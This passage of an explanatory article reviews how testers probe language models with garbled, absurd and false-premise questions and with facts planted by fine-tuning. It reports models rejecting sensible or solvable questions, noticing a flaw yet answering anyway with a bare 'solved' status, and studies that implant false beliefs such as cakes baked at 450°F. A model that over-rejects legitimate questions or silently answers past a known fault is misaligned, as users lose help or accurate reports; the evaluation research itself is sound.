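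The average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and 5.4 with Llama's. Raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own but a 6 after reading Llama's context, in which lightning made the figures in a portrait appear to run. Neither model's context made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

Olsen and Padó report that raters judged 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical when shown without a context and 24.5% when shown with one. These percentages probably include every sentence that at least one person rated 1. With a context, only 56 of about 800 ratings, or 7%, were 1s. The raters also agreed only weakly, so a tester should not rely on one person's opinion that a prompt is meaningless.

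The sentences were complete and grammatical, and the models had to look for a context for them. The study shows that many odd sentences can be given a meaning, but it doesn't show that a model looks for one when it receives an odd question.

### Is repair just pattern matching?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe recovering meaning from structure as pattern matching, which they consider an ingredient of intelligence. In their view, people do the same when they read blurred or misspelled text. A sceptic could accept this description but argue that if a model only matches a garbled prompt to familiar text, a successful repair is no evidence that it understands anything.

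Zimmerman and colleagues concede that almost everything in their study of constructed languages is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes. They argue against the narrower claim that surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur together, are enough to explain what models write. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one with thinking and one without. There were three families of tasks:

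- **Stories.** One prompt asked for an ordinary story. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story, and a third asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking, the listed pairs typically made up 0.2% to 2.1% of the letter pairs in the second kind of story and 57% to 71% in the third. Llama, a base model, showed no reliable difference between the two.
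- **Double verbs.** The models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb. When the instructions said that the two should be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in all the models.
- **Translation.** The models translated between invented systems under 15 or more constraints. In the hardest task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and some of its answers were exactly right. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and those of OLMo and Llama were 0.

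The story task is the most useful for trivia testers because the same letter pairs had very different effects depending on what the prompt said about them. Including the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make most models use them. But the task's instructions were clear and asked for strange output, whereas a nonsense question is unclear and its answer is ordinary. The study makes it more plausible that a model could act on a repaired meaning, but it doesn't show that any model repairs nonsense questions.

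Other results suggest that models use structure unevenly. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that models consistently favoured plausible meanings in sentences with nested clauses, while plausibility affected people less consistently. A model can therefore reach a sensible answer from the words with little help from the grammar. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could interpret invented words from their context, but did not extend a restriction on familiar adjectives to invented ones. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun, as in "the asleep child", and they also avoid this with invented adjectives of the same type. The models avoided it only with familiar adjectives.

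A tester can find out which patterns an answer depends on, even though whether to call all this pattern matching is partly a matter of definition. "Who tuaght Plato?" and "Who ddi Plato taech?" are both garbled and mention the same person and activity, but the answers are Socrates and Aristotle, respectively. A model that responds only to the association between "Plato" and teaching should give the same answer to both. If it gets many such pairs right, it must be using the structure of the questions to work out who did what to whom. This would show that the model can repair a damaged question, although it might still not do so for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has much less to recover.

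### Control prompts

The following controls apply this reasoning to nonsense prompts. The table shows which result would favour each explanation.

| Control | Repair | Entity association | Template cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the name: "Quickly sit it clouded?" | Asks what "it" is | No steady answer | Some country |
| Swap the name: "Quickly sit Picasso clouded?" | Answers a likely question about Picasso, or asks what is meant | Something linked with Picasso, such as "painter" | "Spain" |
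| Keep the name but ask something else: "Waht fodo do tehy eat in Paris?" | A food | "France" | No help, as the template is new |
| Ask what the question meant | Usually "Where is Paris?" | No steady interpretation | A question about location, even with "Picasso" |
| Ask whether it makes sense | "No", with a likely correction | "No" without a correction, or "Yes" | Same as for entity association |
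| Give it to people | Most also answer "France" | Few answer "France" | Few answer "France" |

**Removing the name** tests whether the rest of the prompt is enough to produce a country. If the model still names one when there is no place to locate, the template or the random words must be responsible. Replacing "Paris" with "it" also changes the template slightly, from a proper noun to a pronoun. An invented name would preserve the template but could suggest a country by its sound, so it is best to try both.

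Swapping the name works only if the new name belongs to a different domain, because with "Cairo" all three explanations predict "Egypt". Even "Picasso" has some association with Spain, so the tester should first try each name in several neutral prompts and choose people whose names rarely produce a country as the model's first response.

Asking something else about Paris works best with a question that is garbled but still readable. The clear version, "What food do they eat in Paris?", can show whether the model is just responding to the name "Paris", but not whether it can repair a garbled question. If the model answers a misspelled version with "croissants", it can repair the question and isn't just responding to the name. A harder version keeps the original template but changes the random words to hint at food, as in "Quickly eat Paris baked?". A model relying on the template should still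 answer "France". If it names a food instead, the template isn't controlling the answer, but the model may have either repaired the question or just associated "eat", "baked" and "Paris" with food.

The most direct control is to ask the model what the question meant. The model may invent an interpretation to justify an answer it has already given, so the tester should ask in a new conversation, without showing the answer, and repeat the question several times. Suppose a model gives the right country for 60 of 200 nonsense prompts and, when asked what they meant, usually interprets 15 of those 60 as questions about location. Reading the nonsense as a sensible question could then reasonably explain up to 15 of the right answers. The true number may be lower, because asking for an interpretation encourages the model to look for one.

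A model that doesn't mention a problem with the question may still have repaired it. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next grading schemes in which some cases fitted no category and others fitted several. The model could answer "none" or "several", but it usually chose a single category, although it got every control item right. A bare "France" could be a silent repair of the same kind, so the tester should allow replies longer than one word and record separately whether the model comments on the wording, whether it states a corrected question and whether it gives the expected answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) does something similar for replies in which researchers have secretly swapped a word, with judges noting separately whether the model remarks on the odd word, whether it still answers correctly and whether it becomes incoherent.

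Asking whether the question makes sense is a weaker control. A model may say that a prompt is nonsense and still guess what the writer wanted, as a person might. Both models in Olsen and Padó's study rated the odd sentences as less sensible than people did, even though the models could invent contexts that made many of them meaningful. The control is of little use for base models. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, reports preliminary tests in which base models could write implausible sentences but had trouble writing truly meaningless ones. A tester should check that the model accepts normal questions before relying on its judgement of the others.

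**Giving the same items to people** shows whether "France" is a reasonable response. Participants should not see normal questions about cities first, because these would suggest how to interpret the nonsense, and they should be allowed to say they don't understand. If most of them still answer "France", the prompt is a poor test of whether a model ignores meaning. If hardly anyone does, the model is less likely to have found a sensible interpretation, but it still may have, since models can recover meaning that people miss. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults heard or read a 600-word story full of invented words. Only 38% then identified "stronk", which stood for "cricket", as an insect, though nobody did without the story.

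People and models may also respond to different cues in invented names. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 60 Italian speakers on choosing which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. The models agreed with individual participants 49% to 59% of the time (chance is 50%), while a simple program based on letter sequences reached 66%. Real city names are therefore safer than invented ones like "Brellstadt" for comparing models with people.

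## Absurd questions and the option to reject them

An absurd question such as "How many eyes does a blade of grass have?" has a clear meaning, unlike a disfluent prompt such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a reader can see what is wrong with it. A model that answers "one" seems to be completing a familiar kind of sentence without using what it has stored about grass. But early tests with GPT-3 also support another explanation, that the model may have answered because the prompt gave it no way to reject the question. Its answers changed when the prompt allowed it to do so.

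### GPT-3 and the blade of grass

GPT-3 was a base model, so it continued whatever text it received. To get answers from it in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) began each session with five sample questions and their correct answers, mostly about US presidents and baseball. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Thomas Jefferson was president in 1801. But it also answered that a blade of grass has one eye, that a foot has two eyes, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

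Some of GPT-3's wrong answers to questions with false premises still drew on real knowledge. Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, long before the country existed. GPT-3 named William Penn, Richard Bennett, James I and Elizabeth I. Lacker calls these good guesses, since all four were prominent figures with authority over something connected to the future United States at about the right time.

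In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published GPT-3's answers to absurd questions in *The Economist* as evidence of its "mind-boggling hollowness". GPT-3 had told them that the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. When Sejnowski (2022) repeated the questions in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the answers were 10 hours and 33 minutes and 1978. Since the answers changed, GPT-3 was evidently inventing these details, not recalling a false statement from its training data.

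The Channel question is a poor example of an absurd one, though. In 2015 a man walked almost the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours, so a well-informed person could have answered with a time.

### Permission to reject

Lacker warned that GPT-3's behaviour "can change drastically with different prompts". His five sample questions all had proper answers, so the most natural continuation was another answer. Each absurd reply became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing, which made further ones more likely.

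Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt's introduction to say that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and to include two examples of such replies. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the question of how many bonks are in a quoit, which it had previously answered. The first token of "yo be real" had a probability of only 36%, compared with 17.5% for the first token of an ordinary answer.

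*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It missed only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people might also overlook. It rejected a question about the number of eyes on a foot but correctly answered the same question about a chicken and a spider, so it wasn't rejecting questions just for their sentence pattern.

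The false rejections show that a question's wording still mattered. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both sample questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. For instance, it rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" after an example that mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. The total of 29 out of 36 excludes these eight questions and five sensible ones that GPT-3 accepted, such as the one about the chicken. With all 13 included, it accepted 36 of 49, or 73% instead of 81%.

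Sejnowski got a similar change by adding one sentence that told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected the questions about the Channel and the bridge but still answered that the 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona. When he also asked for explanations, GPT-3 rejected "How tall is an ant?" because ants vary in size. Sejnowski thinks people would consider this reply reasoned if a human gave it, but the question is sensible, and a few millimetres would have been a good answer.

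A simple calculation shows why permission can matter so much. Suppose a question contains a sign of absurdity, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and Egypt in one sentence, that is 50 times as common in absurd questions as in sensible ones. Then:

odds that the question is absurd = odds before reading it × 50

If the prompt makes absurd questions look rare, say one in 1,000, the odds that this question is absurd become 50 to 999, or about 5%, so the model is still more likely to answer it. If the prompt suggests that one question in three is absurd, the same sign brings the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%, and the model is more likely to reject the question.

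This calculation supports both sides of the argument. GPT-3's answers to Lacker don't show that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense. But once a model has been told in the prompt to expect nonsense, it needs only a weak cue to reject a question, such as an unusual combination of words, which it can detect without understanding anything about bridges.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was responding to such cues and separating common questions from unusual ones. He let it give an answer, say "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer, or say "yo be real" to nonsense. Of about 25 questions, GPT-3 rejected three meaningful ones, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It made some good distinctions. For example, it rejected a question about the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster but answered "I don't know" when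 Davis asked for the name of Amos's mother. It also answered "I don't know" to some easy questions, such as whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It gave seven other answers, and five were right.

Davis judged GPT-3's performance better than chance but "certainly not reliable". Nearly all of his questions were meaningful, so the test mainly measures how often GPT-3 wrongly rejected meaningful questions and gives little idea of how much nonsense it would have accepted.

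### A test with matched questions

These episodes suggest four rules for a test:

1. Pair each absurd question with a sensible one of the same structure.
2. Include sensible questions that the model cannot answer, to check whether it confuses nonsense with ignorance.
3. Ask every question both with and without permission to reject it, each time in a new conversation.
4. Count rejections of sensible questions as errors.

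A set of questions might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd | "How many eyes does a blade of grass have?" | "None", or an objection |
| Sensible, same structure | "How many eyes does a honeybee have?" | "Five" |
| Sensible but unanswerable | "How many goats did Plato's grandfather have?" | "I don't know" |
| False premise | "In which year did Astrid Lindgren win the Nobel Prize?" | "She never won it" |
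| True premise, same structure | "In which year did Selma Lagerlöf win the Nobel Prize?" | "1909" |

The tester should score these kinds separately. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, also separate impossible questions, questions that the available evidence doesn't settle, and questions with false premises. They found that they could use a model's internal activity to distinguish impossible mathematics and programming questions from answerable ones, even when the model answered the impossible ones.

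If the prompt includes sample questions, the sensible and absurd ones should start with the same words, so that the model can't tell them apart by an opening like "How" or "Where". The sensible questions should also include some odd but meaningful combinations, like Davis's muses and planets.

In a made-up example, a tester asks 50 absurd questions and 50 sensible ones with the same structure. Without permission to reject questions, the model rejects 10 of the absurd ones and none of the sensible ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. With permission, it rejects 45 absurd and 15 sensible questions, a difference of 60 points. The model can evidently tell the two kinds apart much better than its first answers suggested. If it had instead rejected 45 absurd and 35 sensible questions, the difference would still be 20 points, and permission would mostly have made the model more likely to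 reject any question.

### BullshitBench v2

Lacker's questions have been online since 2020, so a recent model's training data may include them along with the right response. Newer tests use nonsense that looks more legitimate. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026) contains 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense, 40 of them about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. It uses 13 techniques, such as referring to a plausible framework that doesn't exist or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

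Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each score every response 2 if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 if it raises a problem but still engages with the premise, and 0 if it treats the nonsense as valid.

Gostev's analysis for Arena, a site that compares AI models, covers 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests this is because training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive.

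By May 2026, the project's page listed 156 combinations. The latest addition, GPT-5.5 chat, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. This is worse than GPT-5.4's 48%, although that figure was for its best setting.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject a sensible question full of unfamiliar jargon. Adding 100 sensible questions with the same structure would fix this.

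Another criticism is that the benchmark rewards models for refusing in a particular way, as well as for detecting nonsense. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* analyses 8,000 published responses and points out that the scoring instructions give 0 to a model that treats nonsense as a metaphor and answers it. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash stated that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it 0. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found that 194 of the 3,242 responses that scored 0, or about 6%, explicitly recognised the nonsense.

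This doesn't explain much of the gap between companies. If those 194 responses received 1 point instead of 0, the average score of OpenAI's models would rise from 0.769 to 0.782 and that of Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. But a search for set phrases misses responses that recognize the problem in different words, and it doesn't show how much style affects whether a response counts as partial or clear pushback.

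The critique also attributes part of the reasoning result to response length. The judges have to assess whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which disadvantages long responses. With more reasoning, Claude models tended to write shorter responses and other models longer ones. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so length can't fully explain the result.

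One of the critique's own examples is also evidence against its argument. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its response to a legal question with a direct refusal. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and assembled an answer from several theories. This looks more like a model accepting nonsense than the deeper understanding that, according to the critique, the scoring failed to reward.

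The project's page describes the goal as detecting nonsense, calling it out clearly and not continuing with invalid assumptions. That is a reasonable goal for a chatbot, since a person who is given a scoring system for "fiduciary intensity" may come away believing that the term means something. But a test of what a model knows needs to score detection and clear rejection separately.

### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

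In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise a fault in a question only when asked about it. They collected over 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students and tested four older models on 1,000 of them. The models received the questions in three ways: plainly, with a hint to report any issue that prevented an answer, and with a direct request to judge whether there was such an issue. The table shows how often the models identified the problem, in rounded figures.

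| Model | Plain question | With a hint | Direct request to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |

The researchers also examined 646 questions that GPT-4 had judged faulty but answered anyway. In about 35% of cases, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one such question, Jake held 561 club cards from a collection of 543. In about 25%, it answered only the part that made sense. For example, when a question equated quenching with tempering, two different treatments of metal, and then asked about enthalpy, GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the mistake.

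The last column of the table probably overstates recognition of faulty questions. All 1,000 questions were faulty, so a model that always replied "Yes, there is an issue" would score 100%. Including sound questions would show how much of the 95% comes from a tendency to call any question faulty.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) did include sound questions. It tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them of possible flaws.

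Among recent models, GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90, but in 11 of these the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". In one problem, the stated gauge reading showed the end of a beam moving down, although the other data implied that it would lift. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside and calculated the rest. Software that read only the status would miss this correction, though a person who read the whole reply would see it.

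Rejection also depended on more than problem-solving ability. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate solvable problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 solvable ones. It rejected each one because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections don't show whether it noticed the flaws.

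Results from a single run can also be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results varied more than the first three runs suggested.

Other studies find a similar gap in different tasks. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models identified flaws in causal arguments 77% to 91% of the time, but in roughly half of all cases the model named the flaw and then ignored it in its final answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that a chatbot can also answer correctly without noticing a false premise. Grok 4 flagged only 59% of false premises in questions about the news but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its search often found the right information. This is a reason to switch off web search when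 testing stored knowledge.

### False premises that a model can use

A model may be more likely to object to a faulty question when it has no information it can use to produce an answer. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested this by adding invented premises to mathematics problems that lacked information needed for the final question. Some premises supplied a usable number and others didn't. One problem, about Jones, required a total in dollars. When the premise was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

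Four models, with 2 to 26 billion weights, flagged the usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than the useless ones. When the premise concerned a person already in the problem, the flagging rate fell from 85% to 55% for the smallest Gemma model and from 91% to 79% for the largest.

Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the price may be reasonable. The prompt didn't restrict the models to the original problem, and "given that" normally introduces something to assume. The premises were also invented rather than demonstrably false, since nothing in the problem contradicted a price of $3. The experiment shows that a model can point out missing information in one question and accept an invented replacement in the next, but it doesn't show that the models ignored an instruction to check the premises.

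Trivia questions with false premises usually contain some information a model can use to answer. "What currency did people use in Oslo, where Astrid Lindgren was born?" names a city, so a model can answer "the krone" without considering Lindgren. A tester who wants the model to check the premise should say so in the instructions and avoid the phrase "given that". The tester should also compare this question with one that contains nothing the model can use to answer.

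### The cost of checking premises

Models that rarely reject sensible questions can still accept many false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on the user's device. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it gave a confident answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. Telling a model to check premises often makes it reject true ones as well.

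*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false premises on four sets of questions. Methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on questions with true ones. To find out why, the researchers gave models individual premises and asked whether each was true. Llama-3-8B rejected 96% of the false premises in one set but accepted only 23% of the true ones. Gemini-3-Flash rejected 92% of the false ones and accepted 74% of the true ones, but it accepted only 33% of true premises about cancer. The high rejection rates were therefore partly due to models rejecting whatever they couldn't confirm.

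The cost of this habit depends on how common false premises are. In a sample of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, the researchers found about 13 with a false premise. They weighted each method's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

Suppose one method scores 2.0 on questions with false premises and 4.9 on questions with true ones, while a stricter method scores 4.5 and 3.5. If 13% of questions have false premises, the expected scores are 4.52 and 3.63, so the stricter method does worse overall. In the study, simply asking the question scored best on this measure. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which may be wrong for medical advice, and the 13% is quite uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100. For a test of stored knowledge, it matters less how often false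 premises occur in ordinary use, and equal numbers of true and false premises make the comparison easier.

Changing the answer format can also make a model solve fewer valid problems. Yang and Wang repeated their test on four Anthropic models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of flaw and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 9, but it solved 19 of the valid ones instead of 24. Sonnet 5.5 went from 27 rejections to 30 and from 29 solutions to 25. Opus 5 improved on both, from 12 rejections to 30 and from 28 solutions to 30, so the new format doesn't always reduce the number of valid problems solved.

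Madiraju got worse results with a prompt that made a small Gemma model label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. The model's accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one model, but it shows that a tester can't assume an instruction to check premises will improve detection.

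### Rejection as evidence of a stored fact

A model can reject the question about the blade of grass using only general knowledge about plants, or a cue that the words don't belong together, so rejecting it is no evidence that the model has stored any particular piece of trivia. Answering "one" is equally weak evidence that facts are missing, since GPT-3 gave that answer in the same test in which it correctly answered questions about giraffes and presidents.

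A question with a false premise about a specific fact is more useful than an absurd one. The tester can ask "At what age did Astrid Lindgren leave Kiruna, where she was born?" If the model replies that she was born in Vimmerby, that is much better evidence that it knows the fact than a bare "That's not true". The tester should also ask the question with Vimmerby in place of Kiruna. If the model objects to that version too, its objection to Kiruna is only weak evidence that it knows where she was born.

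A model that only associates Lindgren with Vimmerby could still produce this correction. To rule that out, the tester can ask a question that relates the two names incorrectly, such as "In which year did Astrid Lindgren die in Vimmerby?" She died in Stockholm in 2002. A language model with an internal model of the facts could correct the place, but one that only associates the names would have no basis for doing so.

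If the model just answers "2002", it may have ignored the mistake and answered the part that made sense, as GPT-4 did with enthalpy. The tester should then ask in a new conversation where Lindgren died. If the model answers "Stockholm", it had the fact available but didn't use it to correct the question. If it answers "Vimmerby", it probably accepted the false premise because it lacks the fact or can't recall it.

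## Planting facts and asking for their consequences

A model that corrects a false premise about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace may have learned where she was born, or it may be repeating the same correction from its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, raise the same doubt about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, which a model could have learned from a biography or from the same question and answer appearing in its training data.

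Planted facts remove this doubt, because the tester knows every wording the model has seen. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses realistic texts about fictional events, which also makes the facts less likely to interact with what the model already knows. A tester can then ask for a conclusion that no training sentence states. Memorised wording and entity associations can help a model recall a fact, but they help much less in working out what follows from it.

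### A metal that melts in the cold

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the models five types of question, none of which had appeared in training.

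| Type | What the question asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes between solid and liquid | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What becomes of it at temperatures under −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn a solid piece of it into liquid | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, the nitrogen is cold enough to melt it |
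| Counterfactual | How it reacts to cooling, "unlike an ordinary metal" | It melts |

A model can answer the recall and paraphrase questions just by associating "Zorvathine" with "melts below −10 °C". The composition question is harder because the model also needs to know that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. The counterfactual question is easier than it looks because the phrase "unlike an ordinary metal" suggests that cooling has the opposite of its usual effect.

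The researchers graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading accepts only the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without answering the question. If the model responds to the question about the vessel by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient grading and fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy gap:

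accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

A large gap means the model can state the fact but often can't apply it. A small gap is harder to interpret without the scores themselves, because a model that has learned nothing scores about zero on both stating and applying the fact, and so has no gap either. Under lenient grading, the original model got 4% of the questions right, and 91% when the prompt stated the fact.

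The gap depended on how the researchers taught the fact. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a practical situation, and a contrast with what people normally believe. The gap was 26–28 percentage points after the repeated statements and 3–4 points after the varied examples.

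The varied examples included consequences, so the model may have been trained on something close to the conclusions in the test. To check this, the researchers trained a model on 24 varied prompts that only restated the fact or asked for it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Repeating the single statement for 192 training steps instead of 24 didn't consistently improve answers to the three harder types of question. Variety in the wording therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training or the worked consequences.

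Testers can use the scores for a fact taught through one repeated sentence as a baseline for when a model can recite a fact but rarely use it. If a model's scores on ordinary trivia look similar, recitation becomes a more plausible explanation for those answers too.

### Facts that disappear after later training

The researchers also planted twenty facts one after another in the smaller model and then tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about these earlier facts when they were planted with repeated statements and 46% when they were planted with varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

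To find out why, they planted one fact and then ten more, varying the training for the first fact and the later ones separately. The table shows the final strict accuracy on the first fact.

| Training for the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the original fact depended on how it learned later facts, and the training for the original fact made almost no difference.

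Even when the model could no longer answer, traces of the earlier facts remained in its probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues measured how probable the model found a standard sentence stating each fact, using the logarithm of the probability (log P):

retained share = (log P at the end − log P before planting) / (log P just after planting − log P before planting)

In a made-up example, planting a fact raises its log P from −40 to −10, and later training lowers it to −19. The retained share of the increase is then 21/30, or 70%. In the experiment with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases, but the median retained share in these cases was 69%. Of the 327 wrong answers to questions about invented things, 225 contained something from a fact planted later.

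This resembles the facts in WikiProfile that a model had encoded but couldn't recall. The evidence is weaker here, though, because memorised wording would also raise the probability of one particular sentence, and the model had learned these facts from a repeated statement. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show the lost answers could be recovered.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the forgetting results. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may account for part of the difference between 1% and 46%. The training also damaged the model more generally. After it was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a set of unrelated tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the facts were in the prompt, it still answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly. A tester can avoid most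 of these complications by planting each fact in a fresh copy of the model.

### Combining a planted fact with another one

Many consequences follow only from combining two facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested whether six models of 1 to 8 billion weights could draw such consequences. They trained the models on real facts from specialised biomedical and academic databases, only about 4% to 6% of which the models knew beforehand. After training, the models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two of them together.

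One model learned, for example, that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The chained question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. Questions like this may account for some of the low scores, because many genes are expressed in embryos and other drugs could also be correct.

The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, when they had to find what two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two drugs. But they had already learned that protein as the answer to a separate question about each drug, so they could have answered correctly by associating it with either drug's name.

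Dai and colleagues also copied the model's internal representation of a name from one layer to another while it worked on a chained question. At the best location, this raised accuracy to between 18% and 54%. In many cases, the missing information was apparently present, but not where the model needed it. Because the researchers searched for the best location, these figures are an upper limit on what such a transfer can recover.

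A model that fails to combine planted facts may still be able to combine other facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, that a character named Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models knew both facts perfectly. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance unless they could write out the intermediate step. But they often succeeded when only one of the two facts was planted. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

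A good consequence question therefore combines one planted fact with one the model already knows, as the question about liquid nitrogen does. The tester should check separately that the model knows the familiar fact, and should ask the consequence question both with and without written reasoning. If a model succeeds only with written reasoning, it may be writing out the planted sentence and then working from it as if it were in the prompt.

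A model can get even a consequence right through a chain of associations. If it has learned that an invented painter, Tova Brell, was born in Egypt, it might answer "Cairo" to any question that mentions Brell and a capital. Planting two facts in each of two copies of the model can reveal this. One copy learns that Brell was born in Egypt and died in Peru, and the other learns the reverse, so both learn the same names and only the relations differ. The tester then asks each copy for the capital of the country where Brell was born.

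A model that has stored the relations should answer "Cairo" in the first copy and "Lima" in the second. A model that has stored only associations has no information to distinguish the two cases. If it picks one of the two capitals at random each time, it will be right in both copies for about 25% of the invented people, and if it always gives the same capital for a person, it will never be right in both. The training sentences should mention the birth first in half the cases and the death first in the others, so that the order of the countries doesn't reveal the answer.

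### Baking cakes at 450°F

An invented metal has few rivals in the model's memory. A false statement about something familiar has to compete with the truth, so it is a harder test of how firmly a model can hold a planted fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false or invented claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They compared three methods:

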